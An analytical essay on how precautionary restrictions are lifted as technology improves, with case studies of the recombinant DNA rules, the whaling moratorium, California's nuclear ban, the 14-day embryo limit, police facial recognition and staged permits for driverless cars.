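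But the government had added 14 members to the committee in December 1978, including six who were not biologists. In February 1982 the committee set aside Baltimore's idea and voted 17 to 3 to keep the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH money. NIH had also shown that it would punish people who broke the rules. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his grants after using the technique on two patients without authorisation in 1980.

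LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, estimated in his foreword to the memoir that Asilomar and the committee had delayed the research by two or three years at most. He thought the caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in 1975. The restrictions were later relaxed in a way that was close to planned, although nobody had said in advance what result would justify each step. The 1978 revision suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them, whereas in 1974 the scientists had stopped work without evidence of harm.

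### Commercial whaling

The International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 in 1982 to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1986 season. It promised a full assessment by 1990, after which it would consider other limits. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the vote. Scientists were too uncertain about whale stocks to use the existing method of setting catches, and governments disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Supporters could therefore have voted for the moratorium because of the scientific uncertainty, which might be resolved, or because they objected to whaling itself, which better data would not change.

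The IWC's scientists spent more than eight years developing the Revised Management Procedure, a method for calculating safe catches from plentiful stocks that was designed to cope with the poor data they expected to have. Governments accepted a draft in 1992 and the final version in 1994. In the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994), they agreed that the procedure completed the main scientific part of the work, but confirmed that the moratorium still stood. Before any whaling resumed, they wanted inspectors and observers, a way to keep total catches within the limits, and all of this written into the commission's binding rules.

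They had good reason to ask for more, because governments had recently learned that the Soviet Union had greatly under-reported its catches, including those of blue, humpback and right whales. Even a perfect formula for safe catches wouldn't protect whales from fleets that lied about how many they killed. As with a weapon and its crew, the method and its users had to be reliable together.

The negotiations over inspection then went on for 12 years. Delegates argued about how many observers to put on ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the chairman, Henrik Fischer of Denmark, proposed a package in which the moratorium would end on a set day and whaling would at first be allowed only in national waters. Some governments objected to linking the inspection scheme to the end of the moratorium. They had agreed that whaling could not resume until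 such a scheme was in place, so those that rejected the link were probably no longer waiting for better inspection.

Japan put its own proposal to a vote in 2005 and lost by 29 votes to 23, with 5 abstentions. Lifting the moratorium required a three-quarters majority, or 39 of the 52 votes cast for or against. Imposing it in 1982 had required the same majority. But once it was in place, just over a quarter of the voting governments could keep it, whatever the scientists found. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse.

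By 2018 the majority was defending the moratorium on other grounds. At a meeting in Brazil, governments voted 40 to 27, with 4 abstentions, for a declaration reaffirming its importance, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018). The Animal Welfare Institute's *IWC67 in Florianopolis, Brazil* (2018) went further, calling all whaling cruel because even the best methods cannot guarantee an instant death. This has the form of a reliability argument, but no hunter could meet the standard.

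The whaling countries complained that the commission had abandoned one of its two tasks. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2018) argued that the 1946 whaling treaty tasked the commission with both conserving whales and developing the whaling industry in an orderly way. The ministry said Japan had negotiated for 30 years, using scientific data, on the understanding that the moratorium was a step towards sustainable whaling. Three months earlier in Brazil, the majority had passed a declaration, the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), which stated that the commission's role had evolved with science, international law and more than a hundred resolutions on conservation.

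The whaling countries' complaint is fair, even though treaty members can change their minds and disagreement about the morality of whaling was on record in 1982, before the science improved. The whaling countries had good reason to expect that better science would lead to new catch limits, and the governments that had changed their goal kept citing the unfinished inspection scheme as a reason to wait.

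The moratorium didn't stop all whaling. Norway had formally objected to it, as the treaty allows, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan caught whales in Antarctic waters from 1987 under permits for scientific research, which Whale and Dolphin Conservation (2013), a campaign group, dismissed as "so-called". In December 2018 Japan announced that it would leave the IWC, stop hunting in the Southern Ocean, and resume commercial whaling in its own waters the following July. Opponents of whaling had thus won an end to the Antarctic hunt, but the IWC lost its authority over one of the main whaling countries.

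### New nuclear plants in California

A 1976 California law bars new nuclear plants until there is a "demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste" (LegalFix, *Section 25524.2*). A federal agency must have approved the method. The state's energy commission must then find that the technology or means exists and report its reasons to the Legislature, which can reject the finding. This condition for lifting the ban is more precise than those the whaling commission and the DNA scientists wrote.

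According to the Sierra Club's *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act* (2026), the utility PG&E had hoped to build ten nuclear plants along the coast and fought the law up to the US Supreme Court, where it lost in 1983. The court held that only the federal government could regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, but it accepted California's argument that the state's concern was economic, because plants with nowhere to put their waste might have to shut down or run up unpredictable costs. Supporters now tend to describe the condition as a safety measure. Haakon Williams, director of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, said in Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium After AB 2647* that the ban had always depended on finding a safe way to dispose of the waste.

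Fifty years later, the energy commission still has not been able to make the finding. The United States has no permanent site for the waste, and the federal project to build one remains untouched, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*. The institute, which represents the industry, considers current temporary storage safe. If it is right, the condition is stricter than safety requires.

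California's condition for new nuclear plants has lasted mainly because the companies that want to build them can't meet it themselves. Even a reactor that never failed would bring a company no closer to a permit, because the permit depends on a waste site that only the federal government can approve. The federal government has little reason to hurry for California's sake, and residents near any proposed site have good reasons to resist. A firm that makes prescribing software, by contrast, can reduce the software's errors and ask for another test.

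The law also exempted the existing plants at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre, although they produced the same kind of waste. A 2011 ballot proposal would have extended the condition to them, but it never took effect. The exemption makes more sense if the law's purpose was to avoid making the waste problem bigger than if waste was reason enough to stop a plant from operating.

Pressure to lift the ban rose in 2026, partly because AI data centres need so much electricity. *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for repeal. In April a California Assembly committee rejected AB 2647, a bill to loosen the law. Half a dozen earlier attempts over 20 years had also failed.

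Repealing the ban might not change much. Ralph Cavanagh, who represented the Natural Resources Defense Council in negotiating an agreement to close the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, told Insurance Journal (2026) that no utility or power producer in California had "the slightest interest" in technology so expensive and inflexible. If he is right, the ban has survived partly because it stops very little that companies would otherwise do.

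### The 14-day limit on human embryos

The 14-day limit was also easy to keep at first. Since 1990 British law has forbidden scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, and many other countries have adopted the limit in laws or ethics codes. Some also use the appearance of the primitive streak, an early structure that forms at about that time, as a limit. The 14-day limit is a principled restriction, adopted as a compromise with people who think embryos deserve protection. It has no exit criterion, since nobody proposed that it should end when scientists got better at growing embryos.

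For a long time, nobody could have broken the 14-day rule on embryo research. Embryos died in the laboratory after 11 or 12 days at most, according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site critical of later changes to the rule. Then in 2016 researchers kept embryos alive for almost 14 days. Scientists who had accepted the rule when it didn't restrict their work now wanted to do experiments that it prohibited.

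In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), whose guidelines many scientists and journals follow, removed growing human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited activities. Scientific American reported that reviewers would instead consider proposals case by case. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, notes that the task force that revised the guidelines included some of the researchers behind the 2016 breakthrough. Their expertise was useful, but they also stood to gain from the change, as the molecular biologists at Asilomar had.

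The society ended its ban on longer experiments and called for public discussion of them in the same revision. The Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, complained that it was unclear what would justify an experiment past the limit. ASHBi (2021), a research institute at Kyoto University, summarized an essay by scholars there who worried that dropping the 14-day limit could mislead researchers and policymakers into thinking it no longer mattered. ASHBi said that scientists everywhere had treated the limit as an international rule, partly because of the society's guidelines. The scholars wanted each country to decide for itself and not change its law automatically.

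The society's decision could not change any law. A survey cited by The Hastings Center covered 22 countries that do a lot of research. Of the 17 that allowed research on human embryos, 12 had the 14-day limit in laws or guidelines. The United Kingdom, Sweden and South Africa were among the countries with a legal limit in 2021. ISSCR's *Guidelines for Stem Cell Research and Clinical Translation* (2025) changed the 2021 version only for embryo models, which are structures that scientists grow from stem cells to imitate an embryo.

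Where the limit was only a guideline, the 2021 revision greatly weakened it, because scientists' own profession no longer prohibited going further. In Britain the limit is law, so a scientist who wants to grow an embryo beyond 14 days needs Parliament to change it.

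## Did better accuracy end the limits on police facial recognition?

Police facial recognition is the closest thing AI has to a test of whether "not yet" restrictions end when the technology improves. Starting in 2019, several American cities, one state and some companies limited police use, partly because the software made more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people. Developers then cut the error rates sharply, which was a reason to lift the limits. Some limits ended, but rarely because anyone had shown that the software had become good enough.

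Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. A border gate makes a one-to-one comparison between a traveller and a passport photo. Detectives usually run a one-to-many search, comparing one image, often from a security camera, with a database that may hold millions of faces. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and the software alerts officers when a face resembles one on a watchlist.

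### The study that started the argument

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by sex and skin type. The worst product misclassified the sex of 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

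The products guessed whether each face belonged to a man or a woman. Police use facial recognition to find a particular person among many, so the study didn't measure how often a search would point to an innocent one. But it did give a plausible reason to expect problems in police searches too. Two collections of faces that researchers commonly used for testing were 79.6% and 86.2% lighter-skinned, so developers could miss a weakness with darker faces.

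The companies responded quickly. When Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test for a 2019 paper, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17% at IBM, 4% at Face++ and 1.5% at Microsoft. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, had an error rate of 31%. Amazon correctly objected that guessing gender and matching identity are different tasks, but this left open how well its matching worked.

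### How far the errors fell

Developers submit facial recognition software to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests it on photographs they have never seen. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018), the main collection held 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people. The best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. In early 2023, software from the French company Idemia matched 99.88% of mugshots correctly, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC on a harder test, which also required false alarms to stay below a set rate.

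Weaker products have improved too. In a one-to-one test on border photographs in March 2026, the software ranked 112th missed only 1.08% of true matches, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

Patrick Grother, who runs the tests, added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with later photos of himself. Ten current programs ranked him first even when the search photo showed him in full profile or in shadow (Grother 2026, in *Face Recognition*). Three photos still caused problems, and with one of them he ranked outside the top 50.

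Differences in error rates between groups have been harder to remove than average errors. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that many programs wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces in one-to-one comparisons, though some of the most accurate programs showed much smaller gaps. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes these false matches mainly to similar faces, which software can confuse even in flawless pictures, so better photography won't close the gaps. Missed matches depend more on lighting and camera angle.

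NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an example in which one-to-many searches for East Asian women raised false alarms about 200 times as often as searches for East European women. For West African women the figure was 19 times. These figures partly reflect the makeup of the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, because a larger group gives the software more chances to raise a false alarm. After adjusting for group size, both rates were roughly 50 to 60 times that of East European women. The gap depends on the product, and NIST also highlighted a result in which no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

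### What happened to the limits

| Limit | Latest position | Part played by accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's pause on police use, 2020 | No end date; still in its terms in 2025 | None. Amazon was waiting for Congress. |
| Axon's refusal to put it in body cameras, 2019 | Trial began in Canada in late 2025 | The original reason, but no outside body confirmed that it had gone |
| San Francisco's ban, 2019 | In force, though police asked other forces to search for them | Small. The city mostly cited rights. |
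| New Orleans' ban, 2020 | Partly reversed in 2022 | None. The council was worried about crime. |
| Virginia's near-ban, 2021 | Lifted in 2022, back since July 2026 | A 98% test was a condition of use |
| Court ruling against South Wales Police, 2020 | Live use resumed | Tests for bias met one of the court's objections |
| EU ban on live use, applied from 2025 | In force, with exceptions | No accuracy figure would end it |

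Three companies promised limits on facial recognition within days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive told Congress that IBM would no longer sell general-purpose facial recognition, and condemned its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Amazon barred police from using its face-matching service for a year, hoping to give Congress time to write rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

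None of the three companies made its return depend on an error rate. Amazon and Microsoft left it to Congress to set the conditions for ending their limits, and Congress has passed no such law. Amazon extended its pause "until further notice" in May 2021, with an exception for finding missing persons. In 2024 Microsoft added a ban on US police using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM interpreted its promise narrowly. In 2023 it won a contract worth about £55 million to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, which included face matching, and said that this was not the mass surveillance it had renounced. The promises probably cost the companies little, and they did little to stop the police, who could buy from specialists such as Idemia, NEC and Clearview AI.

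Axon, which makes most of the body cameras that American police wear, based its limit more purely on reliability. In 2019 its ethics board concluded that facial recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use" on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. Most of the board resigned in 2022 in a dispute over drones armed with Tasers. The Associated Press reported that in December 2025 police in Edmonton began testing Axon cameras that checked faces against a watchlist of about 7,000 people. The company called this early field research and acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle still affected accuracy, especially for darker-skinned people. Testing the cameras is a sensible way to learn whether they are reliable, but Axon chose the test itself, and the board that had set the condition was no longer there to judge the results.

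### City bans and ways around them

San Francisco became the first large American city to ban police facial recognition in May 2019. Its supervisors wrote that the danger to civil rights outweighed the claimed benefits, and that the technology would worsen racial injustice and put residents under continuous monitoring. Some supporters of Boston's 2020 ban had narrower objections. The city's police commissioner, William Gross, who is Black and said he could be misidentified, told councillors, "Until this technology is 100%, I'm not interested in it." Campaigners for a permanent ban could agree with him as long as the software made mistakes.

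California barred facial recognition in police body cameras from 2020, after the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's software to compare state lawmakers with mugshots and got 26 false matches. Amazon replied that the group had set the similarity score too low for police work. The ban had a sunset clause, so it could end without lawmakers finding that the software had improved. It expired in January 2023, after a bill to extend it failed.

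Elsewhere, police got around the bans through other agencies, which the bans did not cover. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which found a match. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, had received results from a neighbouring force at least 13 times.

The New Orleans council banned facial recognition in December 2020. It openly reversed course in July 2022, when murders were rising and the mayor and police wanted the technology back, and allowed its use in investigating violent crime. Early results did not suggest the technology had become reliable on the city's images. Politico obtained records of 15 searches up to August 2023, 14 of them for Black suspects. Nine found no match, and three of the other six pointed to the wrong person.

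The new rules in New Orleans also failed to limit police to searches for specific suspects. The Washington Post found in 2025 that a private group, Project NOLA, had been sending officers live alerts from more than 200 cameras since early 2023. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests. The police chief paused them that April, and council members then proposed to legalise live use. The city had moved from a ban to live scanning in about two years, and nobody had to show an error rate.

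### Virginia's 98% test

Virginia is the only American case with a numerical accuracy standard in its law, though its 2021 ban did not include one. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 537* (2021) barred local and campus police, but not the state police, from buying or using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorised it. Several lawmakers later said they had regarded the ban as temporary, to give them time to evaluate the technology.

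In March 2022, after eight months, Virginia's legislature voted to lift its ban, over objections about privacy and higher error rates for people of colour. The new law allowed police to use software that NIST had tested and that had reached "at least 98 percent true positives" in one or more relevant sets of photographs, according to LegiScan's *VA SB741* (2022). Performance could vary only minimally with race, skin tone, ethnicity or sex. Police could not track people in real time or cite a match as grounds for a warrant. The act did not require 98% for every demographic group, although summaries often state that it did. Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* criticised the threshold because one set of photographs was enough.

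State officials interpreted the test in a way that made it even weaker for police work. Under the Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025), software qualified if it reached 98% on either five sets of one-to-one comparisons or three sets of one-to-many searches. A program could qualify by checking whether two photographs showed the same person, although detectives would use it to search a database. NIST considers searching harder because the software must give a low score to every wrong face in the database, not just one.

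A true positive rate also covers only searches for people who are in the database. Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches, and the offender is in the database in 600 of them. Software that ranks the right person first 98% of the time gets 588 of those right. In the other 400 searches, the offender is not in the database, but software set up to produce leads still returns the most similar faces. The first name on the list is therefore wrong in 412 of the 1,000 searches. A perfect score on Virginia's test would reduce that only to 400.

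An examiner can reject many of those names if the scores are low or the faces clearly differ. This is much harder with blurred street images, which can produce false matches with high scores. Grother compared a face measuring 32 pixels by 24 with an ordinary photograph of someone else, and the software gave the two a high similarity score. When a face turns away from the camera, missed matches and false matches both become more common. NIST (2019) estimated that, in at least 5% of images, true and false matches get such similar scores that a person has to decide between them.

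Grother said in June 2026 that a face search will always succeed if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database with a photo that is not too old, and the search image is unaltered and reasonably clear. Even then, he warned, twins, covered faces and deliberate attacks can cause problems. Virginia's 98% is good evidence of what the software can do under roughly those conditions, but it shows little about how reliable the software is with a grainy picture of a stranger who may not be in the database.

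Virginia never found out how the software performed in practice. Lawmakers had asked for a report on its use, including its accuracy across demographic groups. *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services, 2025) found that no department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. The agency then surveyed the departments, and 151 of the 154 that gave usable answers said they hadn't used it. Of the other three, two had withheld their data because of continuing investigations, and one didn't know it had to report. Departments that had never considered the technology most often said they lacked the money or hadn't thought of it. The report made no recommendations because there was no data to analyse.

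The 2022 law expired on 1 July 2026, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) records the expiry but no replacement. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* has gone back to the 2021 wording, and the same expiry clause applied to local police. The near-ban thus returned although the software had kept improving. The 98% test for the state police came from the same law, according to the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, so it lapsed too. Because the 2021 act never covered the state police, they apparently now face fewer specific limits than before, while local forces face more.

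### Wrongful arrests

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. This is certainly an undercount, since defendants often don't learn that police used the software. Nobody knows how many searches police have run, so the cases are more useful for showing where the process goes wrong than how often.

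Robert Williams's case came up in Virginia's debate. Detroit police had used facial recognition to search for a shoplifter filmed in grainy video from a watch shop, and the software returned Williams's driving licence photo as a possible match. The match was wrong, but a match is only a starting point for an investigation. Detectives then showed his picture in a line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. They arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020. Insurance Journal reported a state delegate's account that an officer told Williams the computer had said it was him.

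In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Software had matched a video image with an old mugshot of her, and the victim had then picked her out of a set of photographs. Nobody had described the suspect as pregnant. The victim's identification wasn't independent evidence, because the software had already picked out someone who looked like the offender, and a witness shown that face is likely to make the same mistake.

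Better software would have prevented some of these arrests, but only if the real offender was in the database and would have ranked higher. It wouldn't stop officers from treating a lead as proof. The Washington Post found in January 2025 that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people based on a match without other evidence. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, described the same fault in Florida, where police treated candidate results as grounds for arrest.

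The Federation of American Scientists considers it insufficient to have a person check each match, because the software is often better than people at recognising faces, and its remaining errors come in difficult cases that people may be unable to correct. An independent alibi check would catch mistakes that a second look at the photographs would miss. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams moved towards requiring independent evidence. It forbids police to arrest anyone on a facial recognition result alone, or on a line-up that directly follows one. This rule would still be useful if the software were 99.9% accurate.

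### Britain tests for bias and keeps the cameras

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully on Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff. Officers had too much freedom to decide who to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not require a particular error rate or rule out the technology.

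The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police and published its results in 2023. At the setting the forces used, the software recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. With 10,000 people on the watchlist, it wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that setting, but at lower settings the software wrongly flagged Black people more often. South Wales Police resumed live use. This is the closest police facial recognition has come to a planned lifting of restrictions, because a court identified missing evidence and an outside laboratory supplied it.

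Results on the street have been better than the laboratory's figure. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure the size of any bias, but enough to leave open whether the system is biased. The laboratory's finding doesn't settle that question for every setting and crowd in which police might use the system.

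British police were less careful with searches of stored images. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that a test of the software behind the national police database had found false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 0.04% of searches for white people at one setting. Police leaders had raised the score required for a match in 2024 to reduce the bias, which cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the leaders reversed the change a month later. For about a year, police had evidence of the bias and a way to reduce it, but kept the lower score to get more leads. The Home Office said it had bought a new program that showed no significant bias.

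New rules are coming. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the privacy regulator called on police in August 2026 to follow its recommendations on handling the data. *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) describes October rules for immigration officers that include accuracy thresholds and safeguards for watchlists. On 4 November, the government announced legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (Home Office, 2026). The government starts from the position that police will continue to use the technology.

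### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country that wants to use the exceptions must pass its own law, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In the preamble, lawmakers mentioned biased errors, but also the feeling of constant surveillance and the risk that people would stay away from protests. Because the conditions concern the purpose and approval of each use, police would normally still need approval even if the software made no errors.

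American campaigners take a similar view. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the Electronic Frontier Foundation's long-held position that the technology is too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not". *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reports that in September 2026 members of Congress reintroduced a bill to halt federal use until Congress explicitly authorised it. Like Virginia's 2021 act, the bill would let lawmakers end the halt without any evidence on accuracy, or keep it despite excellent evidence that the technology is accurate.

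The groups that wanted a permanent ban on police facial recognition have mostly kept the same reasons as the software has improved. Defenders of the technology may suspect them of changing their reasons, as the majority on the International Whaling Commission did once the science improved. But San Francisco's supervisors included monitoring and civil rights in their ordinance in 2019, when the software was much worse. Better accuracy strengthens the objection to monitoring, because a system that recognises everybody is better at following them.

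## How were driverless cars and AI prescribing let in by stages?

American lawmakers had little evidence of how police facial recognition performed in real searches when they changed their limits on it. Regulators in California and Utah have tried to avoid that problem with driverless cars and prescribing software by using **staged permission**. A company may do a little at first, under close supervision, and must produce evidence from that stage before doing more.

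A regulator that allows 50 cars or 100 patients gets evidence from real use and limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt. If a fault appears, the regulator can send the company back a stage. But each stage provides evidence only about its own conditions, and the next stage usually adds new conditions.

### California's steps

Two state agencies control driverless taxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers for rides.

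| Stage | Who permits it | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | No earlier stage |
| Testing with nobody at the wheel | DMV | 50,000 test miles with a safety driver |
| Deployment, or opening the cars to the public | DMV | 50,000 test miles without a driver |
| Paid driverless rides | Public Utilities Commission | The DMV's deployment permit and a passenger safety plan |

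The mileage figures come from the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), which announced rules adopted in April. Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles. Companies must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Once their vehicles are on the road, they must report collisions, miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that stop and can't move.

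The required 50,000 miles is far less than the roughly 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show that a car has no more reported crashes than human drivers. A car that crashed ten times as often as people do would still have about a 39% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without a crash. The mileage requirement screens out the worst systems, and the DMV has to rely on the safety case to judge the rest.

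Few companies get through all the stages. Analysts for the California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one, and described Waymo as the only autonomous vehicle company with a deployment permit. Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver.

### How Cruise lost its permits

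In August 2023 the utilities commission let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco. City officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. Its software misjudged what had happened, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, mainly because it said the cars were not safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and had not told them about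 the dragging. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it.

Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so the DMV had in effect sent it back to the first stage. The suspension of its driverless permits had no end date, and Cruise never got them back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

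The DMV could quickly send Cruise back to an earlier stage only because it found out what had happened. Regulators depend on companies for much of their information about failures, and a company has the most reason to play down a failure when it could lose a permit over it.

### Waymo's record and the freeway bar

Waymo has gone further than any other company in California. By its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

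In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's permitted area to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. That month Waymo also began offering the public rides on freeways, which led to a new kind of failure. In May 2026 several of its cars drove into stretches of freeway closed for construction, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides. Its June recall report to federal regulators described more than a dozen such incidents. In some the software had put avoiding another hazard first, and in others it had failed to recognise the roadworks, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It was the sixth recall of Waymo's fleet. Earlier ones dealt with flooded roads, stopped school buses, and collisions with gates and utility poles.

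Later in the year Waymo resumed freeway driving, starting in Phoenix (Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). The failures also recurred, and on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

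On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, for testing as well as public rides (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars still carry passengers on city streets.

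### How both can be true

Waymo's good record and the DMV's order are compatible, because they concern different roads and different events.

Waymo's overall figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers is an average over 270 million miles, so it mostly reflects the places where the cars drove most. We could learn almost nothing about freeway safety from it, even if it is accurate. Public freeway rides had run for only about six months before the May pause, and only in some of Waymo's cities. If 5% of Waymo's miles were on freeways, human drivers had the same injury crash rate on both kinds of road, and Waymo was no safer than they were on freeways, it would need 86% fewer injury crashes on city streets to reach 82% overall.

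The injury count also leaves out near misses such as the Route 101 incident, which Waymo pointed out "did not involve any injuries or collisions". The DMV was worried about a car entering a closure at speed while a crew was working there. Events like that are too rare to show up in crash statistics until somebody has died, so a regulator who wants to prevent them has to act on incursions that hurt nobody.

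Drunk and distracted people also drive into roadworks, and a careful comparison with Waymo would count them. But people make these mistakes separately, while copies of one system can all make the same mistake, as three Waymo cars did at the same closure.

Waymo also chose the human drivers it compares itself with, although it has a lot of data to support the comparison. The evidence on deaths is much more limited. Even the full 270 million miles fall just short of the 275 million death-free miles needed under Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

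The freeway ban is narrower than Cruise's suspension. The April rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. The DMV could therefore keep Waymo off freeways without stopping its city service, where Waymo's evidence is strongest. A regulator who can only allow or forbid a whole service may hesitate to act on a problem that affects a small part of it.

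### What Waymo has to show

The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not published a numerical threshold or a date for lifting the restriction. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with officials to resume freeway service.

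The condition concerns the failure itself, which makes it a better exit criterion than most, and the DMV is clearly the body that verifies it. But "reliably" is open to interpretation, and the restrictions and corrections the department introduced after May did not prevent the November incidents.

Waymo can collect the evidence without putting road crews at much risk, because it still tests on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. Showing with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one closure in 1,000 would require them to handle about 3,000 closures in a row correctly. The specialists would have to let the software make each decision and record every time they took over.

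### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has applied staged permission to medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can agree to suspend a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, and can extend the suspension twice. The agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement, and either the office or the company can end it at any time.

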